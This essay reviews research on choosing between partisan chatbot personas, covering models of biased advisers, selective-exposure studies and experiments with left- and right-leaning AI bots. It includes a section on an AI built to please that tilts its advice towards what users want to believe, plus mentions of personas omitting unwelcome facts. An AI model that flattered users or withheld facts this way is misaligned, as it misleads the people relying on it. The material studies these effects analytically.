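Suppose the libertarian persona reports A in 70% of the cases where A is true, but reports B in only 30% of the cases where B is true. Otherwise it gives no verdict. The socialist persona again does the opposite. A user who starts with 0.7 confidence in A and asks the socialist persona goes wrong only when B is true and the persona fails to report it, which happens in 9 questions out of 100. She is right on the other 91, compared with 79 if she asks the libertarian persona. Because the socialist persona usually reports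 B when B is true, she can be fairly confident in A when it gives no verdict.

Chatbots probably show both kinds of bias, since Fu and colleagues found more one-sided omissions when users stated an opinion. As a rough rule, a user might ask a persona that shares her view for its verdict, and ask an opposing persona for facts that her own side prefers not to mention.

*How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2021) reports a 2018 experiment that tested whether people can tell these situations apart, with 344 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The computer drew a ball from an urn of 20 orange and green balls, and participants knew how many there were of each colour. Before guessing the ball's colour, they chose between two computerised advisers, one biased towards each colour. They could see exactly how often each adviser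 would give each signal, and a correct guess could earn them $10.

According to Charness and colleagues' 2018 draft, participants picked the more informative adviser 64% of the time when the bias was by commission and 52% when it was by omission, which is close to chance. They had understood the task, because they picked the better adviser 89% of the time in control problems where one was plainly better. Their mistakes also made a difference to their guesses. Compared with simply betting on the more common colour, people who picked the better adviser improved their guesses about seven times as much as people who picked the worse one.

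About 70% of participants followed a recognisable rule, allowing for two slips in twelve choices. Of these, 35% chose correctly under both kinds of bias, and another 35% always chose the adviser biased towards the colour they already thought more likely. Another 17% always chose the adviser biased the other way, and the rest chose the adviser most likely to give a definite answer.

The colour of a ball has no political meaning and the odds changed from round to round, so the people who always chose the agreeing adviser weren't protecting a belief they cared about. In a survey afterwards, many participants defended the rule they had used as a good strategy. Charness and colleagues concluded that these people had misjudged how informative biased sources are. Loyalty and emotion also affect real choices of news, but some menu users may pick an agreeing persona simply because they have misjudged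 which one would teach them more.

When the researchers assigned advisers to some participants, even those who habitually sought agreement learned more from the better adviser. The draft estimates that always having the better adviser would have raised their learning from 41% to 77% of the achievable maximum. It is less clear that a menu could produce the same benefit by publishing each persona's concession rate, because participants saw the exact probabilities and still chose badly.

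### How sensible choices can preserve a mistake

Consulting a like-minded source can be reasonable each time and still keep someone wrong for a long time. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, starts from much the same observation as Calvert. A person with a strong view needs strong evidence to change it, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on weak grounds is of little use to her, and she prefers like-minded advisers. If their advice is coarse, such as a bare yes or no, most of it will reinforce her view.

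Suppose, for example, that B is true and the rent-control user brings the libertarian persona a new piece of evidence on the same question each week. Each time, the persona has a 40% chance of conceding. There is about a 22% chance that it answers A three weeks in a row, and by then she will be 92% sure of A, which is false. She has been unlucky but has made no error of reasoning, and she still gives an 8% chance to B.

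She may then stop asking, because the surer she is, the less she expects another consultation to change her decision. Her first consultation improved her chance of being right by 12 percentage points, but after three agreeing answers another would add only about 3. If she thinks a consultation is worth the trouble only when it adds at least 4 points, she stops there and keeps the false belief. Suen also concludes, more generally, that biased beliefs take longer to correct and can last forever if information takes effort to get.

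Two people can also move apart this way, even when both reason well and choose the more useful adviser. Say a second user gives A a probability of 0.3 and consults the socialist persona, which agrees with him. If A is true, the libertarian persona answers A to the first user, and there is a 60% chance that the socialist persona answers B to the second. If it does, their beliefs move from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.8 and 0.2.

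This is the best theoretical case for the worry that menus entrench beliefs, because it doesn't require users to be vain or personas to be dishonest. But it does depend on the advice being coarse, such as a yes or no. A chatbot can also give its evidence, and a user who reads the evidence may notice that it is weak. She can also ask what would count against the answer. If she reads only the first sentence of the answer, she still gets only a yes or no.

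### Shared values

So far the user and the persona have differed only over a question of fact. People also choose advisers who want the same things they do, which is a separate reason to consult an ally. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) built on Calvert's model. A policy maker has to decide whether to undertake a project worth *p* + *ε* to her, where *p* is how far she already leans towards it and *ε* is a quantity between −*t* and *t* that she doesn't know. The adviser knows *ε* but has his own lean, *a*, and recommends the project whenever *a* + *ε* is positive.

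Her best adviser is one with *a* = *p*, because he recommends the project exactly when she would want it if she knew what he knows. She should ignore an objection from an adviser whose lean is below 2*p* − *t*, because he objects so readily that she still expects the project to be worthwhile after hearing him. If *t* is 10 and she leans towards the project by 4, she should ignore objections from anyone whose lean is below −2.

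This fits many political questions better than the worked example does, because those questions depend on priorities as well as facts. A persona that shares the user's priorities can weigh the facts as she would, while one with different priorities may get every fact right and still give her a recommendation she has no reason to follow.

The policy maker's best choice changes when she has to persuade somebody else. If parliament must approve the project and its decisive member is sceptical enough, Letterie and Swank find that she should choose an adviser closer to that member's view, because that adviser's endorsement is more convincing. A menu user preparing for a council meeting has the same reason to consult an opposing persona, since a concession from the socialist persona will impress a socialist councillor more than libertarian arguments will.

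Human advisers who share your view may also know less than those who don't. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Menu users mostly avoid this trade-off because one model plays all the personas, so they know the same things unless the operator gives them different sources.

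### Competing personas

Defenders of side-by-side answers hope that competition between personas will bring out the truth, as competition between barristers is supposed to do in court. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this happens. In their setting, the interested parties can withhold a fact but can't lie about it, because the listener can verify what they report. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the key condition: all the information comes out as long as, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

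A sophisticated listener may not need competing sources. Suppose she knows that the city publishes yearly figures on rented homes and asks the libertarian persona about them. She can expect the persona to quote the figures if they favour its side, so if it changes the subject, she can infer that they don't. But this works only if she knows that the figures exist and which way the persona leans, and a label can show her only which way it leans.

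Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough when the listener is less sophisticated or less informed. For example, suppose rent control made almost no difference to the city's housing supply. The menu's libertarian persona would look for harm and its socialist persona for benefits, so both could leave out the lack of effect. A user who read both answers carefully could then conclude that the effect was large and that only its direction was in dispute.

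Adding personas helps if one of them has a reason to report what the others leave out, so the choice of personas matters. The reader who wanted personas that Hall's prototype lacked therefore raised a valid concern about information as well as fairness. Accuracy matters just as much, because language models sometimes invent facts. The result applies only if users can check the personas' claims and actually check some of them.

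### An AI built to please

The personas in these models favour a side, and a commercial chatbot may also have a reason to please its user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than the user and whose goals include both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

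Sophisticated users expect this and filter out the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less than they would from a purely accurate AI. In the model, the AI's messages respond less to the facts, and scepticism can't fully make up for that. Similarly, subtracting two corrects a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, but no adjustment can recover the changes missed by one that hardly responds to temperature and shows only whole degrees. Users who underestimate the AI's incentive mistake its accommodation for information. Their political preferences then distort their beliefs about the facts, and they become more polarised.

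Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict. Someone who hopes that rent control works, but suspects that it doesn't, is more exposed to the distortion than someone who both hopes and believes that it does. This goes against the usual picture of an echo chamber. A plausible reason is that the AI can do little to please someone who already believes what she wants to, whereas the doubter would be glad to be wrong.

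The contented partisan, whom critics of menus tend to have in mind, may therefore not be the user most at risk. The operator can't tell from a click on "socialist" whether the user shares socialist hopes, accepts socialist claims about the economy, or both. This doesn't matter if the persona gives everyone the same arguments, but if it adapts to please each user, those with doubts are most at risk.

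Egorov and Sonin propose measuring the problem without changing the facts, by varying a person's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately and seeing how the advice changes. A tester could tell the socialist persona that she hopes rent control works but doubts it, then start again as someone who fears that it works. The method should show how closely the persona's answers follow the facts, which is similar to what the concession rate measures in the simpler example.

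### Which assumptions hold in a real menu

A menu with honest labels meets one assumption well, because users know which way each persona leans. They don't know how often each one concedes, and no operator seems to publish the figure, so users have to form their own impression. That impression can be wrong. In the model in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024), people judge sources by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can produce large ideological differences in which sources people trust, even when they see a diverse set. A user may therefore rate a persona that shares her view as accurate mostly because it agrees with her.

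She could learn more by asking the persona about settled questions on which its side turned out to be wrong. Somebody would have to choose those questions fairly, and a persona that admits an old mistake may still be stubborn about a current dispute.

The worked example also assumed that the libertarian persona never concedes B when A is true. Real personas may do so, because language models tend to give way when users push. If this one wrongly concedes in 10% of the cases where A is true, its concession no longer settles the question. After hearing "B", the user should still give A a probability of about 0.37, and she is right on 75 questions instead of 82. Once the rate of false concessions passes about 17%, the persona helps her decisions no more than one that never concedes.

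Repeated answers can also mislead. In the three-week example, each answer rested on new evidence, but asking the same persona the same question three times mostly produces the same answer from the same training data, so the repeats shouldn't raise her confidence much. Agreement between personas shouldn't raise it much either. If one model plays them all and has a fact wrong, the libertarian and the socialist may both repeat the error, and the user will mistake it for a point that one side reluctantly conceded.

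The case for choosing an ally is strongest when a person can consult only one adviser. A menu relaxes that restriction by making a second opinion almost effortless to get. Suen's users get stuck in their views because getting more information takes effort, so a menu should make it easier for them to get unstuck, provided they still think the question is open enough to ask.

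## How often people choose agreeable news

Consulting an ally can be sensible, but psychologists first explained the habit as a way to relieve discomfort. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people feel what he called cognitive dissonance when something conflicts with an opinion or decision they have committed to, and that they relieve it by looking for support and neglecting evidence on the other side. If people generally behave this way, most users of a viewpoint menu will pick personas that agree with them, which is the first premise of the worry that menus entrench beliefs.

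*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes an early experiment that fitted the theory well. In 1961 a researcher asked mothers whether genes or environment had more influence on a child's development, then let them choose between speeches in favour of each view. The mothers overwhelmingly chose the speech they already agreed with.

But when Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965, they found that experiments contradicted the theory about as often as they supported it. Freedman and Sears accepted that people mostly hear from their own side, but thought people's surroundings could explain this. A rich voter may hear mainly Republican arguments because her friends and neighbours are Republicans, even if she has never avoided Democratic ones.

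In *Selective Exposure to Information*, Sears and Freedman (1967) applied similar reasoning to a study of the 1940 presidential election. Republicans had read mostly pro-Republican material, while Democrats had read both sides equally. But the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much on its campaign, so there was more pro-Republican material to read. After allowing for this imbalance, Sears and Freedman concluded that the Democrats had been the more selective readers. A menu would offer every persona equally, so users' picks would show their own preferences more clearly than reading habits did in 1940.

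### The size of the preference

Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people gave an opinion or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of article titles, half supporting their view and half opposing it. On average, they preferred material that agreed with them by 0.36 SD, which means odds of nearly two to one. The preference was stronger for political topics, at 0.46 SD.

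The table shows how much the rate of choosing agreeable news varied. The shares come from reversing the formula Hart and colleagues used to convert choices into standard deviations. They assume a choice between one agreeing item and one opposing item.

| Situation | Preference for agreement (SD) | Share choosing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Political topics | 0.46 | 70% |
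| Topics tied to personal values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Other topics | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 55% |
| Agreeing material from weak sources | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeing material more useful for a task | 0.54 | 73% |
| Opposing material more useful for a task | −0.39 | 33% |

The preference reversed when opposing material was more useful for a task the participants had to do. For example, people who expected to take part in a debate wanted to know the other side's arguments. Opposing material was more useful to only 11 of the 300 groups of participants, but their preference for it was about as strong as the usual preference for agreeable material.

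Having a stake in the right answer made less difference. People didn't choose more evenly when a topic could affect their own lives, such as a choice of career or the risk of cancer from smoking, though Hart and colleagues had expected them to. People seem to look at the other side when they have a use for it, not just because they care about the answer.

Participants confident in their views had a weaker preference for agreement (0.23 SD) than those who weren't (0.45 SD). This fits Egorov and Sonin's model, in which users with doubts are the most exposed to a chatbot built to please.

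People also chose agreeable and opposing articles about equally often when the articles came from weak sources, such as a 15-year-old giving financial advice. A menu of personas that argue well might therefore lead to more one-sided choices than a menu of personas that argue poorly. But the studies nearly always offered agreeable and opposing articles of the same quality, so it is hard to tell which side's quality affected people's choices.

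About five in six of the groups were university students, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier. The few groups that included other adults more strongly preferred information they agreed with, so the table may understate how selective ordinary users would be.

Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau it was "good news" that people will seek out the other side about one time in three. Whether this offsets the times they choose views they agree with depends on how strongly each kind of choice affects them.

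### Seeking agreement without avoiding disagreement

People who pick an article they agree with may want support for their opinion or may want to avoid challenges to it. Most experiments can't separate these motives, because choosing one article means passing over another. *Echo chambers online?* (Garrett, 2009) measured them separately. In early 2005, Garrett recruited 727 readers of the left-wing website AlterNet and the right-wing website WorldNetDaily. They saw short descriptions of five current news stories and ticked as many as they wanted to read. Then they rated how much they expected each story to support their opinion and how much they expected it to challenge their opinion, on scales from 2 to 10.

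Each extra point of expected support raised the odds of a participant ticking a story by about 28%, while each point of expected challenge lowered them by only about 6%, too little for Garrett to be sure the effect was real. Three in five participants called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share, so the sample should have been more inclined than most people to avoid the other side.

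Once participants opened a story, they spent about 9% longer on it for each extra point of challenge they found in it. They were reading opposing arguments, though Garrett points out that people may read such arguments slowly because they are looking for flaws.

Garrett's results are somewhat encouraging for menus, since people who want support for their views don't necessarily want to avoid other views. But news stories usually contain more than one view, so his readers could get support and challenge from the same article. Garrett expected people to choose agreement if they had to pick between a source that almost always supported them and one that almost always challenged them. A menu of strongly partisan personas would offer nearly that choice.

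### What labels do

Users can roughly predict what a persona will say from its label. Iyengar and Hahn (2009), in *Red Media, Blue Media*, tested how much such labels affect which news stories people choose. In spring 2006 they showed 772 registered American voters real headlines, each with a randomly assigned logo from Fox News, CNN, National Public Radio (NPR) or the BBC. Another 251 voters saw headlines from the same pool without logos. On each of six subjects, participants chose one of four stories or clicked "can't say".

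The same story attracted different readers depending on its logo. Republicans preferred Fox and had only about a 10% chance of choosing a story labelled CNN or NPR. Democrats avoided Fox about as strongly, but split their choices among the other outlets.

The effect was larger for politics, race and the Iraq war, but a Fox logo also nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans chose stories about travel and sport. Readers choosing those stories probably weren't avoiding uncomfortable arguments, so habit and trust in the outlet must matter too. Menu users might likewise leave a favourite persona switched on for questions unrelated to politics.

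All four headlines on the screen covered the same subject, so the logo influenced choices more than it normally would. On an ordinary news site, a reader choosing between a story about her home town and one about a war may click on the first without noticing who published it.

### Paying to avoid the other side

*Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions* (Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, 2017) tested whether people would give up money to avoid reading opposing views. In September 2015, 202 Americans said whether same-sex marriage should be legal, and were then told to read eight statements against their own view and answer a question about each. They would enter a draw for $10, but they could read eight statements they agreed with instead if they accepted a draw for $7. About 63% chose the $7 draw, as did 62% in a repeat with 245 people. Supporters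 and opponents of same-sex marriage chose it at nearly the same rate.

The price was lower than it looks. The researchers didn't tell participants the odds of winning, and if all 202 were competing for a single prize, the switch cost each of them about one and a half cents in expected winnings. The experiment also had no comparison group choosing between statements on a neutral subject. It shows which statements people preferred, but provides little evidence of how much they would give up to avoid the others.

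Frimer and colleagues also asked people to rate their interest in various activities. Americans were about as interested in hearing from voters on the other side as in taking out the rubbish, though they would rather listen than have a tooth pulled. They knew less about their opponents' reasons than about their allies', so familiarity with the arguments doesn't explain their reluctance. They expected listening to take effort, frustrate them and damage their relationship with the speaker. Across all the studies, which involved 2,417 people, liberals and conservatives were about equally reluctant.

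In a poll before Canada's 2015 election, Conservatives were keener than undecided voters to hear from their own side but no less willing to hear from the left-wing New Democrats. New Democrats were also keener than undecided voters to hear from their own side, but they were less willing to hear from Conservatives. Only 28 Conservatives and 41 New Democrats took part, so the difference between the parties may not mean much, but the Conservatives' answers support Garrett's point that a person can seek agreement without avoiding disagreement.

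People avoid opposing views partly because they overestimate how unpleasant hearing them will be. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) found that Hillary Clinton's voters overestimated how bad they would feel watching Donald Trump's inaugural address. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators. They expected to disagree with more of what they heard than they did. Correcting these expectations reduced selective exposure by 24–34%.

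That reduction is useful, but it leaves most of the preference in place. It also depends on people hearing something better than the caricature they expected.

The evidence for Festinger's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour he wanted to explain. Kiil notes in *Looking for relief* that direct tests of the explanation are very rare and have generally not supported it. Minson and Dorison compared it with two other explanations, reluctance to make a mental effort and naive realism (the illusion that one sees things objectively), and found the strongest evidence for naive realism. People under that illusion may see little point in listening to opponents who they think have the facts wrong.

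### What people read on their own

Records of everyday browsing look much less partisan. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) used browsing data from 2015 and 2016 to measure the slant of Americans' online news diets. According to Nieman Lab's summary of his findings, *Republicans and Democrats read a lot of the same news* (2020), Democrats and Republicans read many of the same sources, and most people didn't read much about politics. But a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted websites. Guess told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that perhaps 10% of social-media users live in ideological bubbles.

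Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* that browsing records leave out television, which has a larger news audience than the web. Someone who reads a mainstream website for ten minutes and then watches partisan cable news all evening would look moderate in Guess's data.

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) measured what people saw separately from what they chose. During the American election seasons of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results shown on their screens. The researchers also collected the links volunteers followed from Google and the websites they visited overall. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did.

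The gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat grew as people had more say in what they read:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News links they followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Differences in people's searches, age and background largely explained the small gap in the results Google showed them. Their own choices widened the gap. Robertson and colleagues concluded that these choices led people to partisan news more than Google's algorithm did.

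Even the largest of these gaps is modest. On the same scale, Fox News scores 0.608 and MSNBC scores −0.624, so someone who read only Fox News and someone who read only MSNBC would be about 1.23 apart. The actual gap between strong partisans across all their news was 11% to 17% of that. But the scores are for whole websites, so a Republican and a Democrat who read opposite opinion columns in the same newspaper would score the same.

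Visits to unreliable news sites were concentrated among even fewer people. About 12% of participants made 90% of those visits in both years, and many of them were older people who identified as strong Republicans.

### Why experiments look more partisan than daily reading

The studies that Hart and colleagues collected from outside the laboratory found the same average preference as those conducted inside it, 0.36 SD, so the laboratory setting is unlikely to be the explanation. A more likely one is that in both settings somebody gave participants a choice between two sides. People rarely face such a choice in ordinary life. They open a familiar website, search for something or follow a link from a friend, and much of what they find is either mainstream or not about politics.

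Experiments also make everyone choose, including people who would never read a political article on their own. A participant with little interest in politics who picks the article that matches her views counts as a selective reader, even though her browsing records would show her reading about other things, such as the weather.

A few enthusiasts can account for most partisan reading. If ten people in a group of 100 read 30 partisan articles a week and the other 90 read one each, the ten account for 300 of the 390 articles, or 77%. People who follow politics closely may also favor agreeable news more strongly. In Iyengar and Hahn's experiment, the divide between liberals and conservatives was wider among politically interested participants for stories about race and Iraq, but not clearly wider for the other four subjects.

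### From news to personas

Users of a viewpoint menu would choose which side to hear from, as participants do in the experiments. That is a reason to expect their choices to look more like the experimental results than like browsing records. The labels are also more explicit than a television logo. People have to know something about Fox News to guess its politics, but almost anyone can guess what a "conservative" persona will say, so labels might influence people who don't follow the news closely.

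Other differences make menus look better. Most experiments force people to give up one side to hear the other, whereas a menu user can ask both personas the same question within a minute. When Garrett let participants select as many stories as they liked, they selected 58% of them. Users also don't have to worry about hurting a persona's feelings, which was one of the reasons people gave Frimer and colleagues for not wanting to listen. And the usual preference for agreeable information reversed only when people had a use for the opposing side, as a user preparing for a debate or council meeting would.

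Making opposing viewpoints easy to reach probably won't be enough to get users to choose them. Opposing news sites have been a click away for decades, and strong partisans still tend to choose sites on their own side.

The main thing a menu lacks is a shared front page. A large news site shows Republicans and Democrats many of the same stories, and Google showed them much the same sources. Choosing a persona is more like typing in the address of a favourite website. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google* quotes Robertson and colleagues, who describe Google's contribution to unreliable news reading as small compared with other routes, including going directly to preferred sources. If a persona answers every question from the start, the user may never see the default answer that other people get. Hall's invitation design avoids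 this by giving everyone the default answer first.

The moderate news diets that Guess found depend partly on mainstream sites that everybody visits, so they probably make menus look safer than they are. The experiments probably exaggerate how many people would pick a persona. If most users have little interest in politics, they will stay with the default answer, and only those who already care most will open the menu. Among them, the share of picks that match the user's views could easily exceed the 70% implied by Hart and colleagues' figure for political topics.

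Usage figures could mislead an operator about how many users prefer agreement. Guess told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that a publisher with a lot of engagement can't tell whether it comes from a large part of the public. Similarly, if personas that agree with the user answered 80% of a menu's sessions, most users might prefer agreement, or a few might be using those personas heavily. The operator would have to count users as well as sessions to find out.

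## Which AI people choose and which they trust

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports the closest thing so far to a trial of a viewpoint menu. The researchers built two chatbots for checking political headlines, one leaning left and one leaning right, and asked 293 Americans to pick one. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right bot. There was no moderate bot, and 75.4% of moderates chose the left one.

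### A choice between two reading lists

Both bots ran on GPT-5.1. Each had a system prompt with instructions to reflect a left-wing or right-wing ideology, and a filter limited its web searches to outlets on that side. Each answer had to open with a verdict (true, false or unverifiable) and cite at least three sources, including a professional fact-checker such as Snopes where possible. Blue and red badges marked each source's slant.

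The choice screen listed examples of the outlets each bot would use, but didn't call either bot liberal or conservative. The left bot's list was The Guardian, The Huffington Post, MSNBC, The Daily Beast and Mother Jones. The right bot's was The American Conservative, Breitbart, Fox News, The Daily Caller and Newsmax.

The moderates' choices make it doubtful that liberals wanted agreement more than conservatives did, as they first seemed to. If moderates show how attractive each list was to someone without a side, being liberal raised the share choosing the left bot by 13 percentage points, while being conservative lowered it by 40. Some of these moderates may have leaned left, which would narrow the difference. Still, the left bot probably had an advantage unrelated to agreement, because many people would rather check a fact with The Guardian than with Breitbart.

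A persona labelled "conservative" wouldn't carry Breitbart's reputation, so it might attract more conservatives than the right-wing bot did. Participants also had to choose one bot for all eight headlines they checked, just as users in Hall's design pick a persona in advance. They might have tried both bots if they could have switched between headlines.

### What the bots did to trust in headlines

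He and colleagues also ran a study in which 412 people used both bots, in random order, for four headlines each. In both studies, participants first rated their trust in eight recent headlines on a five-point scale. Half were false, and half favoured each party. They then asked a bot about each headline at least once and rated it again.

The table shows how far trust moved on average, in points on that scale.

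| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change when people used both bots | Change when people chose a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Participants mostly followed the bot's verdict, even when it was wrong. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Participants were less swayed when a bot called a false headline true, perhaps because they already doubted the headline.

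Participants' trust in headlines depended surprisingly little on whether the bot shared their politics. Among people who used both bots, trust in true headlines rose slightly more with the agreeing bot, a difference that He and colleagues call negligible. They found no difference for false headlines.

The exception was true headlines that favoured the other party. Trust in these rose less when participants saw the bot as politically far from them, and more when they saw it as neither close nor far. Even for these headlines, an agreeing bot had no clear advantage over an opposing one. If these results hold up, a persona that seems moderate may be best at convincing users of unwelcome facts.

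People chose bots that shared their politics, but those bots still gave them facts they might dislike, which helps explain why the bots' politics mattered so little. A liberal who chose the left bot was still told that a flattering headline was false, because the bot had to consult fact-checkers and got about nine in ten false headlines right. The result might differ for a persona that hid unwelcome facts, or for a question about values that no fact-checker can settle.

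The right-leaning bot labelled 80–86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning bot. People followed the bots' verdicts even when they were wrong, so conservatives who picked the bot on their own side were slightly more likely to end up distrusting accurate news. The right-leaning bot may have been less accurate because of the outlets it could search. If so, an operator could reduce the problem by giving every persona the same factual sources.

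### Liking one bot and moving towards another

Choosing a bot shows which one a person expects to prefer. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how people feel after talking to one. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK and assigned each a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research. Each person spent three to five minutes discussing the topic with GPT-5, which had instructions to argue for or against it. Participants hadn't chosen the bot and didn't know about its instructions.

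Participants rated bots that shared their opinion higher on every measure. A participant whose opinion was one SD closer to the bot's side rated it about 0.19 SD more competent, trusted it 0.22 SD more, and was 0.16 SD more satisfied. Participants also found agreeing bots warmer and more persuasive. These effects are modest, but the difference in rated competence is striking because the same model powered the bots on both sides.

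Eder and colleagues also made some bots extroverted and others introverted. Matching the user's personality didn't help, and introverts rated the introverted bot lower than extroverts did. Users preferred shared opinions, not similarity in general.

On average, participants' opinions shifted towards the bot's position by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They shifted more when the bot had disagreed with them, and the bots that participants rated as persuasive changed their opinions least.

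Part of the explanation is that people who already agree with a bot have less room to move toward its view. Eder and colleagues doubt that this accounts for much, because only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale. Regression to the mean may account for more. Someone whose first answers overstated her view will tend to give milder answers the second time, which looks like persuasion if the bot disagreed with her and like resistance if it agreed. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell from it how large this effect was.

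Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to which persona taught them something. An operator who ranked personas by users' ratings would favor personas that agree with users, even when an opposing persona had given a user more to think about.

### What people type and what they select

Even before people pick a persona, they show some preference in how they word their questions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was an early study of this, using GPT-4. In it, 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot, and both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

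For each participant, the researchers took the percentage of queries that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference was 1 percentage point for search engine users and 15–16 points for chatbot users. Participants made about three and a half queries each, so chatbot users made roughly half a query more in favour of their view than against it.

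That doesn't necessarily mean search engines make people more even-handed, since the essays were about equally one-sided with either tool. People using a search engine chose which articles to open, and on average they opened 4.5 that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. A chatbot summarises the articles itself, so more of a person's preference may show up in how they word the question.

Sharma and colleagues then built biased versions of the chatbot, which searched only neutral documents and those on one side. They assigned 148 more people to a version that either agreed or disagreed with their views, and compared them with the earlier users of the neutral chatbot. The lean in people's queries was 43% with the agreeing chatbot, 16% with the neutral one and 12% with the opposing one. The agreeing chatbot thus encouraged people to seek more agreement, but the opposing one barely made their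 questions more balanced.

The chatbot may have caused some of this. One participant replied "Yeah, give me that information please" before asking for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which sounds like a reply to an offer. If a persona that agrees with the user ends each answer by offering more arguments for the same side, the user can drift further towards that side without deciding to.

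People assigned to the agreeing chatbot barely noticed its slant. When asked whether the system was biased for or against their own view, they gave it nearly the same score as users of the neutral chatbot gave theirs, while users of the opposing chatbot did notice its slant. A label on a persona would therefore be most useful when the persona agrees with the user, who could easily mistake its slant for neutrality. Participants' attitudes moved 0.27 points further in their original direction with the agreeing chatbot and not at all with the neutral one, but this was on a six-point scale and the difference was only borderline significant.

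Larger and more varied samples show similar patterns in how people word their questions. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, people in two samples, each of just over 500, wrote prompts on topics such as immigration. The prompts gave limited evidence that people sought agreement and no evidence that they avoided disagreement. Garrett found much the same among readers of partisan news.

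The preference was clearer when people could see the options. In another of the three studies, 495 people chose from previews of arguments that ChatGPT offered, and they picked more that supported their view than opposed it. A menu of labelled personas is more like these previews than like an empty text box. Because it sorts answers by political side, it may bring out a preference that people would barely show when typing a question.

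In the remaining study, 970 people read answers that agreed with them, disagreed with them or balanced both sides. They found the disagreeing answers least credible, and after reading one they were more inclined to look for information on their own side. This is a problem for menus that rely on users visiting an opposing persona once. A conservative who tries the socialist persona may go back to the conservative one for a rebuttal. That could still be useful if she compares the two answers, but much less so if she remembers only the rebuttal.

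Some people reacted this way more strongly than others. Across the three studies, people with more intellectual humility (readiness to accept that they might be wrong) were more open to diverse information, whether or not it matched their views.

### Surveys in which neutral answers win

None of these experiments on choice offered people a neutral chatbot alongside the partisan ones. When people rate answers instead of choosing a chatbot, they rate neutral ones highly. The raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey of political slant didn't know which model had written each answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

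In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality. Partisans rated answers slanted towards their own side higher than anyone else did, but still below unslanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a sycophantic AI that echoes their politics.

The ratings may overstate the appeal of neutrality because the same people judged both slant and quality. Readers may be less likely to call an answer slanted if they like it, so some of the "unslanted" answers could be agreeable ones that they mistook for neutral. Sharma and colleagues' participants mostly failed to notice a chatbot's bias towards their own view, which suggests how this could happen.

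Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers were balanced. They took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit and had GPT-5.4 write three answers to each: one for each side, and one with a short paragraph from each side followed by a sentence on the trade-offs. They also collected the default answers of five models. Each of 7,434 Americans then rated four answers without knowing which model had written them or how.

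Approval averaged less than 10% lower for the balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's own side. Approval from the two sides of an issue differed by less than 5% on average. Contrary to Hall's result, partisans here liked agreeing answers best, but only slightly more than balanced ones. Questions about whether people trusted the AI or would use it again produced much the same pattern.

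A small gap in ratings can produce a large gap in choices. If every user rated an agreeing answer 72 out of 100 and a balanced one 68, and always picked the one they rated higher, the agreeing persona would get every pick. In practice, tastes vary and people don't always choose their favourite, but an operator can infer very little from a four-point gap in approval about how many users will click on each option.

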